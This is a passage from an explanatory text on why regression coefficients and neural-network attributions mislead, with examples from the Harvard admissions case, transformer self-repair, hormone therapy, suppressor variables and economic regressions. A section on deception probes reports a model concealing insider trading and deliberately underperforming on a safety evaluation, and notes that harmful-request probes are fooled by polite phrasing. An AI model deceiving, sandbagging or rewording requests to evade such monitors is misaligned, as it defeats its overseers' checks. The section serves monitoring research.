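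The ruling of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) describes the disagreement. Arcidiacono left the rating out of his model because he argued that race affected it. If officers marked Asian Americans down, comparing applicants with equal ratings would hide that part of the penalty. Card included the rating because he argued that it reflected real differences in qualities that Harvard values but the other variables missed. Arcidiacono's coefficient for being Asian American rather than white was negative and statistically significant. Card's was also negative but not significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

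The rating was one of several differences. In his rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, Arcidiacono also criticised Card for including applicants in special recruiting categories and for leaving out interaction terms, which let the effect of one variable depend on another. Card replied in his own report that the rating was an important factor in admissions decisions and that Arcidiacono had no good reason to exclude it.

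Arcidiacono later published his analysis with two other economists in *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom 2022). They estimate that the average Asian American applicant's chance of admission would rise by 19%, or about one percentage point, if Harvard treated them as white. When they hold the personal rating fixed by adding it to the model, the estimated penalty shrinks by less than half. In an earlier version, they disclose that Arcidiacono was the plaintiff's expert witness and Kinsler a consultant for the plaintiff, though the plaintiff did not fund the paper.

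Judge Allison Burroughs, who decided the case, wrote that analysts should generally leave out variables that race affects, because including them dilutes the estimated effect of race. She added that leaving them out also discards relevant information. She therefore had to decide whether race affected the rating. In Arcidiacono's separate model of the rating, an average Asian American applicant had a 17.8% chance of a strong score, compared with 21.6% if race had played no part. Harvard offered no competing model, and the judge accepted that the association was real.

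But she thought the model probably overstated how much race itself lowered the rating. Admissions officers had testified that they did not use race when they gave the rating, and she found them credible. The model also lacked information about applicants' essays, an example of the omitted variables that the next section examines. Teachers and counsellors seemed to write weaker recommendations for Asian Americans, too. Among applicants with the second-best academic rating, about 43% of white students and about 37% of Asian Americans had very strong recommendations.

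Burroughs concluded that most of the gap in personal ratings probably came from "race-affected inputs to the admissions process", such as these letters, though officers' unconscious bias might have contributed slightly. She conceded that nobody had fully explained the gap, but she ruled for Harvard. She also gave weight to evidence from outside the regressions. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard College admissions process upheld* (2019) quotes her observation that the plaintiff had not produced a single admissions file showing discriminatory animus.

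An appeals court upheld her decision in *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard* (2020). The judges distinguished between "race being correlated with the personal rating" and race influencing it, in a passage quoted by The College Fix's *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans, appeals court rules*. In 2023 the Supreme Court reversed the judgment and held Harvard's use of race in admissions unlawful, but did not decide which regression was right.

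Neither regression could have answered the legal question by itself. The total effect of race on admission includes the effects of anything that teachers, counsellors and schools did before Harvard received the application, but the judge wanted to know only about causes inside Harvard's admissions office. A regression that holds the personal rating fixed leaves any bias in that rating out of the estimated effect of race, while one that omits the rating can count a teacher's weaker letter as discrimination by Harvard.

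Holding the rating fixed could also create collider bias. If officers did mark Asian Americans down, an Asian American applicant with the same rating as a white applicant would tend to have better essays. If essays also influenced the final decision, this advantage would hide part of any remaining penalty. Both experts could read every coefficient in both models, but they disagreed about what had caused the rating, which the coefficients couldn't show.

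### Direct and total effects inside a network

Neural network researchers also distinguish direct effects from total effects. In a transformer, each attention head and each layer of neurons adds its output to a running total, which the final step turns into a score for every possible next word. A component's direct effect is how much a word's score changes when the component's output changes but every other component keeps its original activation. Its total effect is how much the score changes when later components can respond. Researchers can estimate the direct effect by passing the component's output through only the final step, and can measure the total effect by ablating the component and letting the rest of the network run.

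McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete plays. They expected a layer's total effect, measured by removing (ablating) the layer, to be larger than its direct effect, because removal should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the score of the right word. Late layers of neurons, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle of the network, where they offset about 70% of the loss in score.

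Researchers call this self-repair. An earlier team had seen it in GPT-2 and suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found self-repair in a model trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of selected facts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score when a head is removed, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

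Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in every model family they tested, but it was incomplete and varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, and the network did better without the head. They traced perhaps 30% of self-repair to a normalisation step that rescales the running total before the network computes its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. Another part came from small groups of neurons that had been cancelling some of the head's output and did less cancelling once the head was removed. They doubted that self-repair had any single explanation.

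Their example of this cancelling follows the same arithmetic as the regression with X and Z. An early component adds x to a word's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7x, so in the earlier notation b is 1 and a × c is −0.7. The early component's direct effect is x, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3x because the subtraction disappears too. A researcher who looks only at direct effects will overrate this component, and one who looks only at ablation may overlook how much it adds. Rushing and Nanda ask whether x or 0.3x is the component's "true effect" but have no answer. They are less worried about researchers who only want to know which components belong in a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and incomplete self-repair will seldom hide those.

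### Replacing deletion with a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu offer a simpler explanation, at least for one task. They argue that some later components always oppose an earlier one, in proportion to the strength of its signal, so the opposition fades when a researcher weakens the signal. On this account, nothing in the network repairs itself after an ablation. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this constant opposition from a backup that switches on only when the component is removed, because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

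One study gave four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. The model had to answer "True" or "False". In each model, one or two neurons, which the study calls the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer.

For each pair, they set the core neuron's activation to

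m + λ × (a − a′) / 2

where a is its normal activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner statement, and m is the average of the two. The dose, λ, says how much of the usual difference between true and false remains. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes between the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the activation that belongs to the opposite answer.

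At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much other components contributed to the right answer. They replaced a later component's activation with the one it takes on the partner statement, after giving the core the corresponding dose there, and recorded how far the score of the right answer fell relative to the wrong one. They call this contribution E. It is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. The proposed law is a straight line:

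E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information about the answer, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. A component with a positive γ is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative γ is a counterweight, which subtracts some of it. In the normal network λ = 1, and a counterweight subtracts less as λ falls.

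A neuron in Gemma's layer 38 shows the pattern. On true statements its contribution was −1.42 in the normal network and +0.47 when the core had the opposite activation. A line through these two points has an own value of about −0.47 and a slope of about −0.95. The study's fits use three doses and a shared slope for true and false statements, so its numbers differ somewhat. On Ahmad and colleagues' account, the neuron responded to the core in the same way throughout, but a researcher who only compared the network before and after the intervention might conclude that the neuron had begun to compensate for it.

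They tested 81 directions that the core could influence, most of them single neurons. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

Three points are a weak test of a straight line, so Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to results at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then ran new experiments at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in the new results, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a component's range. This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear, because many smooth curves would also have predicted well at values between the original three. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and the equation no longer holds.

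The weights also give some information about how steep the slopes are. Counterweights and relays with steep slopes tended to have input weights that aligned well with what the core writes into the running total (rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models). An auditor with only the weights could therefore guess which components respond strongly to the core, but not exactly how strongly or whether they support or oppose it. This alignment isn't specific to the slope, because it correlated about as well with a component's ordinary contribution.

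If Ahmad and colleagues are right, deleting a component is a poorly controlled experiment. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on one statement and −3 on its partner. Setting it to zero puts it midway between the two values, a dose of λ = 0. If the activations are 3 and 1, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, which pushes it well past its value for the opposite answer. Averaging the results over many statements therefore mixes different doses that the researcher hasn't recorded, which could explain some of the noise in earlier studies. Replacing the activation with an average or a random value has its own problems, which a later section describes.

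The evidence covers one task, with one-word answers, in models that were already two years old. Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions to test because their weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks in general. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with the right name, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the law, all as counterweights. This result is encouraging, but Rushing and Nanda found the most disorder in ordinary text, where nobody has yet tried the graded doses. The two studies also disagree about normalisation, which explained at most 4.5% of the effect in Ahmad and colleagues' checks. They may disagree because swapping in a partner's activation doesn't shrink the running total as deletion tends to.

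### How far the parallel goes

Treating a component's direct effect as its importance is the same mistake as treating the smoking coefficient as smoking's total effect. In both cases, the reader takes a number that describes one path to describe all of them. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake with networks. If they ablate a component and see little change, they may conclude that it does little, when it does a lot and other parts of the network cancel most of its effect.

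The mistake has different causes in regression and in neural networks, and it is easier to correct in networks. Epidemiologists have to assume a causal diagram, so Bandoli and colleagues' results depend on whether theirs is right. McGrath and colleagues point out that researchers who study networks know the causal diagram exactly, can read every variable at once and can intervene as often as they like. They don't have to worry about unmeasured variables between layers, as epidemiologists do with stress or birth defects. Although the two economists could not measure both direct and total effects with Harvard's data, anyone with a network's weights and enough computing time can measure both for a component on a given prompt, and so can avoid confusing them.

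Collider bias rarely arises when researchers set an activation themselves, because the intervention cuts the component off from its usual causes. But the choice of prompts can still introduce it. Ahmad and colleagues kept only statements that a model judged correctly, which is a common and sensible practice. Because a correct answer has many causes inside the network, a weak signal from one component will tend to accompany a strong signal from another among these statements, even if the two are unrelated across all prompts. This wouldn't distort the effect measured on any single prompt, but someone comparing activations across the selected prompts could wrongly infer that one component compensates for another.

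An auditor who knows the diagram exactly must still choose which effect to measure, and the choice can matter for safety. Suppose a developer finds a component that promotes a dangerous answer and plans to remove it. Its direct effect may greatly overstate what the removal will achieve. The developer needs the total effect, measured by removing the component in the way planned. Removal may also change what other components do. Several of Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights worked against the right answer in the normal network but supported it once the core's signal was reversed, so a description of their original behavior would have been wrong about the altered model.

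## Coefficients that reflect correlation among the inputs

In the stroke example, the smoking coefficient was wrong because stress, which nobody had measured, affected both smoking and strokes. People often rank the importance of variables by the size of their coefficients and read the sign as the direction of the effect. Both can mislead when the inputs are correlated with one another or with a variable missing from the equation.

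### What a missing variable adds

Suppose an outcome y depends on two variables, x and z:

y = βx + γz + u

Here u stands for everything else and is unrelated to x and z. Suppose also that x and z are correlated, so that z = δx + v, where δ is the slope from a regression of z on x and v is the part of z unrelated to x. An analyst with no data on z can only regress y on x. Substituting for z shows what the analyst will find:

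y = βx + γ(δx + v) + u = (β + γδ)x + (γv + u)

The last bracket is unrelated to x, so the coefficient of x is β + γδ instead of β. Statisticians call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. If the true effect of x is 1, the effect of z is −3 and the slope of z on x is 0.5, the coefficient is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

For example, suppose an hour of tutoring a week raises a pupil's test score by 1 point, and each subject the pupil struggles with lowers it by 3. Suppose also that for each extra hour of tutoring, pupils struggle with half a subject more on average. A regression of scores on tutoring alone then gives a coefficient of −0.5 (1 − 3 × 0.5), and a school that trusted it would cancel tutoring that works. Data on more pupils would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

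The previous section used the same arithmetic to turn a direct effect into a total effect. The added product belonged in that total because one variable changed the other. Here the product is an error, because tutoring doesn't cause pupils' difficulties. The coefficients can be identical in the two situations, so an auditor needs to know what causes what to tell them apart. Adding every available variable to the equation isn't a safe way to remove the error, since one of them may be a collider.

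### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Between 1982 and 1992, US prescriptions for hormone replacement therapy rose from 13.6 million to 31.7 million a year. The drugs relieve hot flushes and protect bones, but *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* attributes part of the growth to hopes that they had other benefits. Observational studies had reported much less heart disease among users. When researchers pooled these studies in 1998, the risk was 30% lower with estrogen alone and 34% lower with estrogen plus progestin.

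One of the largest studies, *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* by Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, followed 70,533 nurses after menopause. It used logistic regression to compare women who were taking hormones with women who never had. After adjustment for age alone, users had 0.54 times the risk of a heart attack or death from heart disease. The ratio rose to 0.61 after adjustment for other risk factors, mainly because users were leaner and smoked less. Adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it only to 0.64. Variables that nobody recorded could still have confounded the result, even though the last adjustment changed it little.

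The Women's Health Initiative trial then randomly assigned 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or a placebo, which makes δ close to zero for every other variable, measured or not. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported 29% more heart disease in the hormone group, or about seven extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. The investigators stopped this part of the trial after an average follow-up of 5.2 years because the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

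Many epidemiologists suspected that women who chose hormones were healthier in ways the regressions had missed. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) tested another explanation in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*. They reanalyzed the nurses' data as a series of trials, each comparing women who had just started estrogen plus progestin with women who had not.

| Comparison | Relative risk of heart disease | 95% interval |
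|---|---|---|
| Nurses, current users and never-users, adjusted for age | 0.54 | 0.46 to 0.62 |
| The same, also adjusted for weight, smoking and other risk factors | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.71 |
| Randomised trial, hormones and placebo | 1.29 | 1.02 to 1.63 |
| Nurses, women starting hormones and women not starting, first two years | 1.42 | 0.92 to 2.20 |
| The same, whole follow-up | 0.96 | 0.78 to 1.18 |

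The apparent protection had almost disappeared. The type of hormone doesn't explain the change, because Grodstein and colleagues' estimate for estrogen plus progestin was also 0.64.

Vandenbroucke (2009), in *The HRT controversy*, explains why the observational studies went wrong. The combined treatment raises the risk of heart disease in the first years, and the extra risk then fades. Most current users in these studies had started long before and were past the dangerous period. Grodstein and colleagues made this worse by recording hormone use from a questionnaire at the start of each two-year period. A woman who started treatment just after returning the form and had a heart attack a year later counted as a non-user. Grodstein and colleagues acknowledged that they could say little about the first months of use.

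Time since menopause also mattered. Hernán and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. Most women in the trial had started treatment long after menopause. The researchers concluded that these two differences in timing could largely explain the gap between the nurses' study and the trial. According to Vandenbroucke, adjusting for the usual risk factors made less difference.

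The reanalysis leaves some doubt because its intervals are wide. It also can't show whether long-term users had a lower risk because of the drug or because the most vulnerable women had already fallen ill. Doctors still disagree about what this means for patients. In November 2025 the FDA, the US drug regulator, began removing cardiovascular disease from the most prominent warning on these drugs.

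The case has become a standard example of confounding, although unmeasured differences between the women seem to have been only part of the problem. The coefficient for "current user" also reflected how long ago those users had started. An auditor could not have learned this from the coefficients in the nurses' regression, because it depended on how the researchers had defined a user.

### Large weights on inputs that carry no signal

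A coefficient can also mislead when nothing is missing from the equation. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recording. One electrode picks up the signal of interest, s, together with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. A second electrode picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d

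x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). Someone who treats weights as a measure of importance would conclude that the signal is equally strong at both electrodes, although the second carries none of it. Statisticians call an input like x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

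Haufe and colleagues' correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much each input varies and how far each pair varies together. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The corrected values are:

for x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

for x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

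The result, (1, 0), gives the covariance of each input with the model's output, and it correctly places the signal at the first electrode only. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives the uninformative input twice the weight of the informative one, and the correction again reduces the larger weight to zero. Conversely, an input that contains the signal may get a small weight. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue and miss the right tissue.

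The correction requires the covariance matrix, which describes the data and is not part of the model. An auditor who knew only the two weights, even exactly, could not make it. Haufe and colleagues show that analysts can skip the correction only when the inputs are uncorrelated, which hardly ever happens in brain recordings.

The corrected values show where the signal is, but an auditor who wants to know how the model will behave needs the weights. If the second electrode came loose and read zero, the model's output would change from s to s + d. The auditor could predict this from the weight of −1 but not from the corrected value of 0.

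### Explanation methods that credit the noise

Many tools for explaining a model's predictions give each input an importance score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of them on artificial 64-pixel images. The signal that separated the two classes of image was in the upper left and lower left corners. A distracting pattern, unrelated to the class, was in the upper left and upper right corners. A linear model could therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left one.

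Most of the tools assigned substantial importance to the upper right corner, as did the model's raw weights. These tools included LIME, which fits a small linear model around one prediction, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Some tools assigned more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left one, which contained only signal. LIME scored about 0.6 at separating signal pixels from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Haufe's correction scored close to 1 when the signal was strong.

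The test somewhat favours the correction, because Wilming and colleagues count an input as important only if it is statistically related to the target. By that standard, calling a suppressor important is always an error, even though the model uses it. They defend the standard with a medical example. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women although the disease is equally common in both. A good model will use sex to adjust the marker reading, and a doctor who sees that sex is "important" may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

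The same problem arises when an analyst removes an input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), from the same group, derives formulas for a model with one informative input and one suppressor. The model's error rises whether the analyst deletes the suppressor or shuffles its values, and it rises more when the noise in the two inputs is more strongly correlated. The rise shows that the model depends on the suppressor, but not that the suppressor carries the signal. Similarly, ablating a network component that only cancels noise can make it look like the place where the network stores a concept.

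Correcting a nonlinear model is harder, because an input's weight changes from one example to the next. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, approximate the model with a linear one around a single example and then apply a version of Haufe's correction, using training data from the surrounding region. They illustrate it with three inputs:

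x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The model must classify whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, which it can do by checking whether (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) is positive. Near an example with s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the product's local weights on x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 3 and 2, so the suppressor x₃ gets twice the weight of x₁. The correction removes x₃ because its covariance with the local output is proportional to 1 − 3 + 2 = 0.

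This calculation assumes that the inputs are correlated near the example as they are in the whole dataset. In a very small region, the correlations weaken and the corrected values become proportional to the original weights. The method therefore requires a region small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate but large enough to preserve the correlations.

In tests on larger artificial images, the method usually beat the other explanation tools. But when shapes could move and rotate against correlated noise, simple edge detectors did as well or better. Edge detectors ignore the model, so a tool could score well in that test by finding the shapes without explaining the model. Edge detectors failed on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the new method's results matched the lesions better. Gjølbye and colleagues say their method needs plenty of representative data in which the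 inputs line up from one example to the next, as they do in standardised medical scans. They also advise readers to treat its output as suggestive.

### Information a probe can find and information a network uses

A linear probe is a regression with activations as inputs, so suppressors can distort it too. Suppose two neurons have the activations s + d and d, like the electrodes. The best probe for s has the direction (1, −1), but the network represents s along (1, 0). A researcher who tries to strengthen s by moving the activations along the probe's direction will also change the second neuron, which doesn't depend on s. Haufe's correction gives the direction (1, 0), and so does subtracting the average activations when s is low from the average when s is high.

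Even a probe with the right direction shows only that the information is present, and the rest of the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks that did not require certain grammatical properties, such as tense. Probes still recovered these properties from the networks' activations well above chance, even when the properties varied at random in the training data.

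A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them for each word. Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's accuracy on the random labels from its accuracy on the real task. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, the margin is only five points, so the 97% is weak evidence about how the network represents grammar. They found that several popular probes had small margins and that simple linear probes had larger ones.

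Control tasks don't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. To test this, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for a property and delete the direction it relies on from the activations. They repeat this until no linear probe can find the property, then measure how much worse the network predicts words. In BERT, an early language model, the accuracy of a probe for a property did not predict how much removing that property worsened word prediction.

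Correlation also complicates removing a signal. In the two-neuron example, deleting the direction (1, −1) turns the activations s + d and d into s/2 + d and s/2 + d. A new probe can still partly recover s, so the researcher has to delete the remaining direction as well. This sets both neurons to zero and removes d along with s. If the network then performs worse, the cause may be the loss of d rather than s. Elazar and colleagues compare their results with those from deleting random directions, which helps to identify general damage but can't show which of two entangled signals the network was using.

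### Probes for deception and harmful requests

Developers would like to use probes as alarms. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. They tested the probes in different settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. The probes gave a deceptive response a higher score than an honest one at least 96% of the time. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

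*False Sense of Security* (2025), by Wang, Wei and colleagues, found that probes for malicious requests did worse on unfamiliar data. On the original data, simple classifiers based on short sequences of words did about as well as the probes. Experiments with altered requests suggested that the probes had learned trigger words and typical ways of phrasing an instruction, not whether a request was harmful.

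The omitted-variable formula helps explain such failures. If most harmful requests in the training data contain certain words, a probe can give those words weight that belongs to harmfulness. The amount of misplaced weight depends on δ, the slope between the words and the harm, and δ changes when someone asks for something dangerous in polite, ordinary language. The deception probes passed a harder test because they worked in settings unlike their training data. They are therefore less likely to rely on a shortcut specific to one dataset, but the new settings could still share with the training data some other feature that accompanies deception.

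A probe that reliably detects deception can be useful as an alarm even if it responds to a by-product that the network doesn't use. Whether the network uses the information matters if a developer deletes the probe's direction and claims to have removed the model's ability to deceive, or if an auditor takes a probe that detects nothing as proof that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

### What full access changes

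In epidemiology, a regression coefficient is usually an estimate of something in a larger population, so it would differ somewhat in another sample. An auditor studying a particular neural network doesn't face this sampling error, because the network's weights are what the computer runs. The auditor can also record every activation, although finding the relevant one among billions may be difficult.

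Interventions are also easy to run. The Women's Health Initiative needed thousands of women and several years to separate the effect of hormones from other differences between women who take them and women who don't. In a network, a researcher can cut an activation off from its usual causes just by overwriting it. Classical confounding is therefore a much greater threat to probes, which are still observational, than to interventions. A probe's labels come from people or from another model, and they may be correlated with a text's topic, length or tone. Its weights also have sampling error, because researchers fit them to a limited set of examples.

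Confounding can return when researchers choose which prompts to contrast. In the example from an earlier section, a researcher moves an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, and the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". The two prompts differ in city, country and landmark. The activation carries every difference it encodes, so the experiment shows that moving it can change the answer, but not which difference is responsible. In the formula, β is the effect of the city, γ is the effect of the country, and δ is 1 because the country changes with the city in this pair.

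The researcher can separate these explanations with a prompt about a landmark in Marseille. If the activation from that prompt changes the answer to "Marseille", the activation carries information about the city or the landmark. If it makes "Paris" more likely, the activation probably carries the country. A second landmark in Paris would help distinguish the city from the Eiffel Tower. Each test takes seconds, while a comparable one in epidemiology might take years.

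Safety properties are harder to isolate in this way. Instructions to lie differ from instructions to be honest in wording and often in the role they ask the model to play. A direction calculated from the contrast may combine deception with these other differences, and intervening along it would then change them all together. To separate them, researchers need cases where a model deceives without being told to, and cases where it answers honestly while discussing lying or playing a villain. They can test only the rival explanations they think of. Random assignment in the hormone trial balanced even the differences between women that nobody had thought of, which writing prompts in pairs does not do.

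## One number averaged over unlike cases

Random assignment deals with confounding, but it doesn't make a treatment work equally well for everyone. A regression usually gives a single coefficient for the treatment, which readers take as an average of the different effects. This reading is often good enough. If a training scheme raises wages by 2% in one town and 6% in another, readers would correctly conclude from any number between the two that the scheme works.

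Whether the coefficient is such a number depends on the weight the regression gives each town. If no weight is negative and the weights add up to one, the coefficient lies between the smallest and the largest effect, so it can't be negative when every effect is positive. Some of the most common regressions in economics don't meet these conditions.

### Positive effects with negative weights

Governments often introduce a law in different places at different times. To estimate its effect, economists use a two-way fixed effects regression:

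outcome = group term + period term + β × treated

The group term accounts for lasting differences between places, and the period term accounts for changes that affect all places alike. "Treated" is 1 where the law is in force and 0 elsewhere. The method assumes that outcomes everywhere would have moved in parallel without the law. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020) found in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* that a fifth of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 used such a regression.

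Their example of what can go wrong has two groups and three periods. Group 1 has the law only in period 3, and group 2 has it in periods 2 and 3. The law raises the outcome by 1 in each group's first period with it, and by 4 in group 2's second period. The average of these three effects is 2, but β is −0.5.

To see why, suppose outcomes would have stayed at zero without the law. Group 1's outcomes are then 0, 0 and 1, and group 2's are 0, 1 and 4. Here β is the average of two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, group 2 gains 1 and group 1 gains nothing, a difference of 1. Between periods 2 and 3, group 1 gains 1 and group 2 gains 3, a difference of −2. The second comparison uses group 2 as the control group, although the law is already in force there and its effect is growing.

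Economists can also write β as a weighted sum of the three effects, with weights that depend on the treatment predicted from the group and the period. The prediction is the share of periods in which the group has the law, plus the share of groups that have it in that period, minus the overall share. For group 2 in period 3 this is 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6, a probability above one, so the actual value of 1 is below the prediction.

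| Treated case | Predicted treatment | Actual minus predicted | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, period 3 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Group 2, period 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Group 2, period 3 | 7/6 | −1/6 | −1/2 | 4 |

The differences in the third column sum to 1/3, and each weight is a difference divided by that sum. The coefficient is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1 × 1 − 1/2 × 4 = −0.5. If all three effects were 1, the coefficient would correctly be 1.

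The weights depend only on who was treated and when, so an economist can calculate them without looking at any outcomes. The fitted equation doesn't contain the treatment dates, so an auditor who has only the equation can't calculate the weights.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille also provide a check on the coefficient's sign, which divides the coefficient's size by the standard deviation of the weights (scaled to average one). The result is the smallest standard deviation of the effects at which the true average could have the opposite sign. In the example, this threshold is about 0.27 and the actual standard deviation is 1.4, so the coefficient's sign can't be trusted.

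### Negative weights in data on school fees

Negative weights are common in real data. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 40% of the weights were negative in a dataset on newspapers and voting. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (Jakiela, 2021) examines 15 African countries that abolished primary school fees between 1994 and 2013, with one observation per country per year. About 26% of the observations after abolition had negative weights, both for primary enrolment (50 of 193) and for secondary enrolment (36 of 138). Most of the negative weights fell on later years in the first five countries to abolish fees, where an effect that builds up slowly would be largest.

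Jakiela argues that negative weights are "not a pathology" in themselves, because they are the right correction if the effect is the same everywhere and at all times. She estimated that the effect on primary enrolment was 20 percentage points. When she tested whether the effect was uniform, she could not reject that it was. The estimate also hardly changed as she dropped the latest years, which reduced the share of negative weights from 26% to 3%. The negative weights therefore seem to have done little harm here.

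But abolishing primary fees can raise secondary enrolment only after some years, when the extra pupils are old enough. The regression estimated this effect at −0.47 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and Jakiela's test rejected the assumption that the effect was uniform. A minister who saw only the two coefficients would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

### Several treatments in one regression

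The coefficient on one treatment can also pick up the effects of another. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár call this contamination bias (*Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, 2024). It can occur even when schools assign pupils to treatments at random.

The working-paper version, first posted in 2021, contains an example with two schools of equal size. Each school randomly assigns pupils to an ordinary class, a small class or a class with a teaching aide. Small classes make no difference in either school, and aides raise scores by 1 point in school B only.

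| | Ordinary class | Small class | Class with aide | Effect of small class | Effect of aide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School A | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| School B | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0 | 1 |

The regression has a term for each school and one coefficient for each treatment. The coefficient for small classes is −0.47, so a harmless policy looks damaging.

The error arises because the equation allows only one aide effect for both schools. The best-fitting value, 0.29, is too low for school B. A higher term for school B makes up some of the difference, but it also raises the predicted scores of that school's other pupils, who gained nothing. Most pupils in small classes attend school B, so a negative coefficient for small classes brings their predictions back down. If aides helped only in school A, the same method would produce a coefficient of +0.47 for small classes.

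The bias disappears if aides are equally effective in both schools, or if both schools divide their pupils among the classes in the same proportions. In general, each coefficient includes the other treatments' effects with weights that sum to zero, so the bias is large only when those weights vary a lot and are correlated with the effects.

The example is a simplified version of Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned pupils in 79 Tennessee schools to these three kinds of class. In the kindergarten data, the estimated effect of small classes on test scores was 5.3 percentile points, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues attribute only 0.16 of that to contamination. For aides, the estimate was 0.21 and the contamination was −0.18. Removing this contamination nearly doubles the estimate, though the amount is small in absolute terms and chance could explain the estimate with or without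 the correction.

The effects differed greatly between schools, with standard deviations of about 11 points for small classes and 9 for aides. But the weights varied only moderately and were almost uncorrelated with the effects. If the schools with the largest effects had also had the most extreme weights, the bias could have reached about 1.5 points in either direction.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues checked eight more studies, bringing the total to nine. The six experiments showed no evidence of contamination. The other three were observational studies of racial disparities, and two of them showed a meaningful amount. Contamination becomes large when the chance of being in each group varies widely with the control variables. Experimenters usually keep these chances similar from place to place, but in observational data they can differ greatly, for instance when some neighbourhoods are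 mostly white and others mostly Black.

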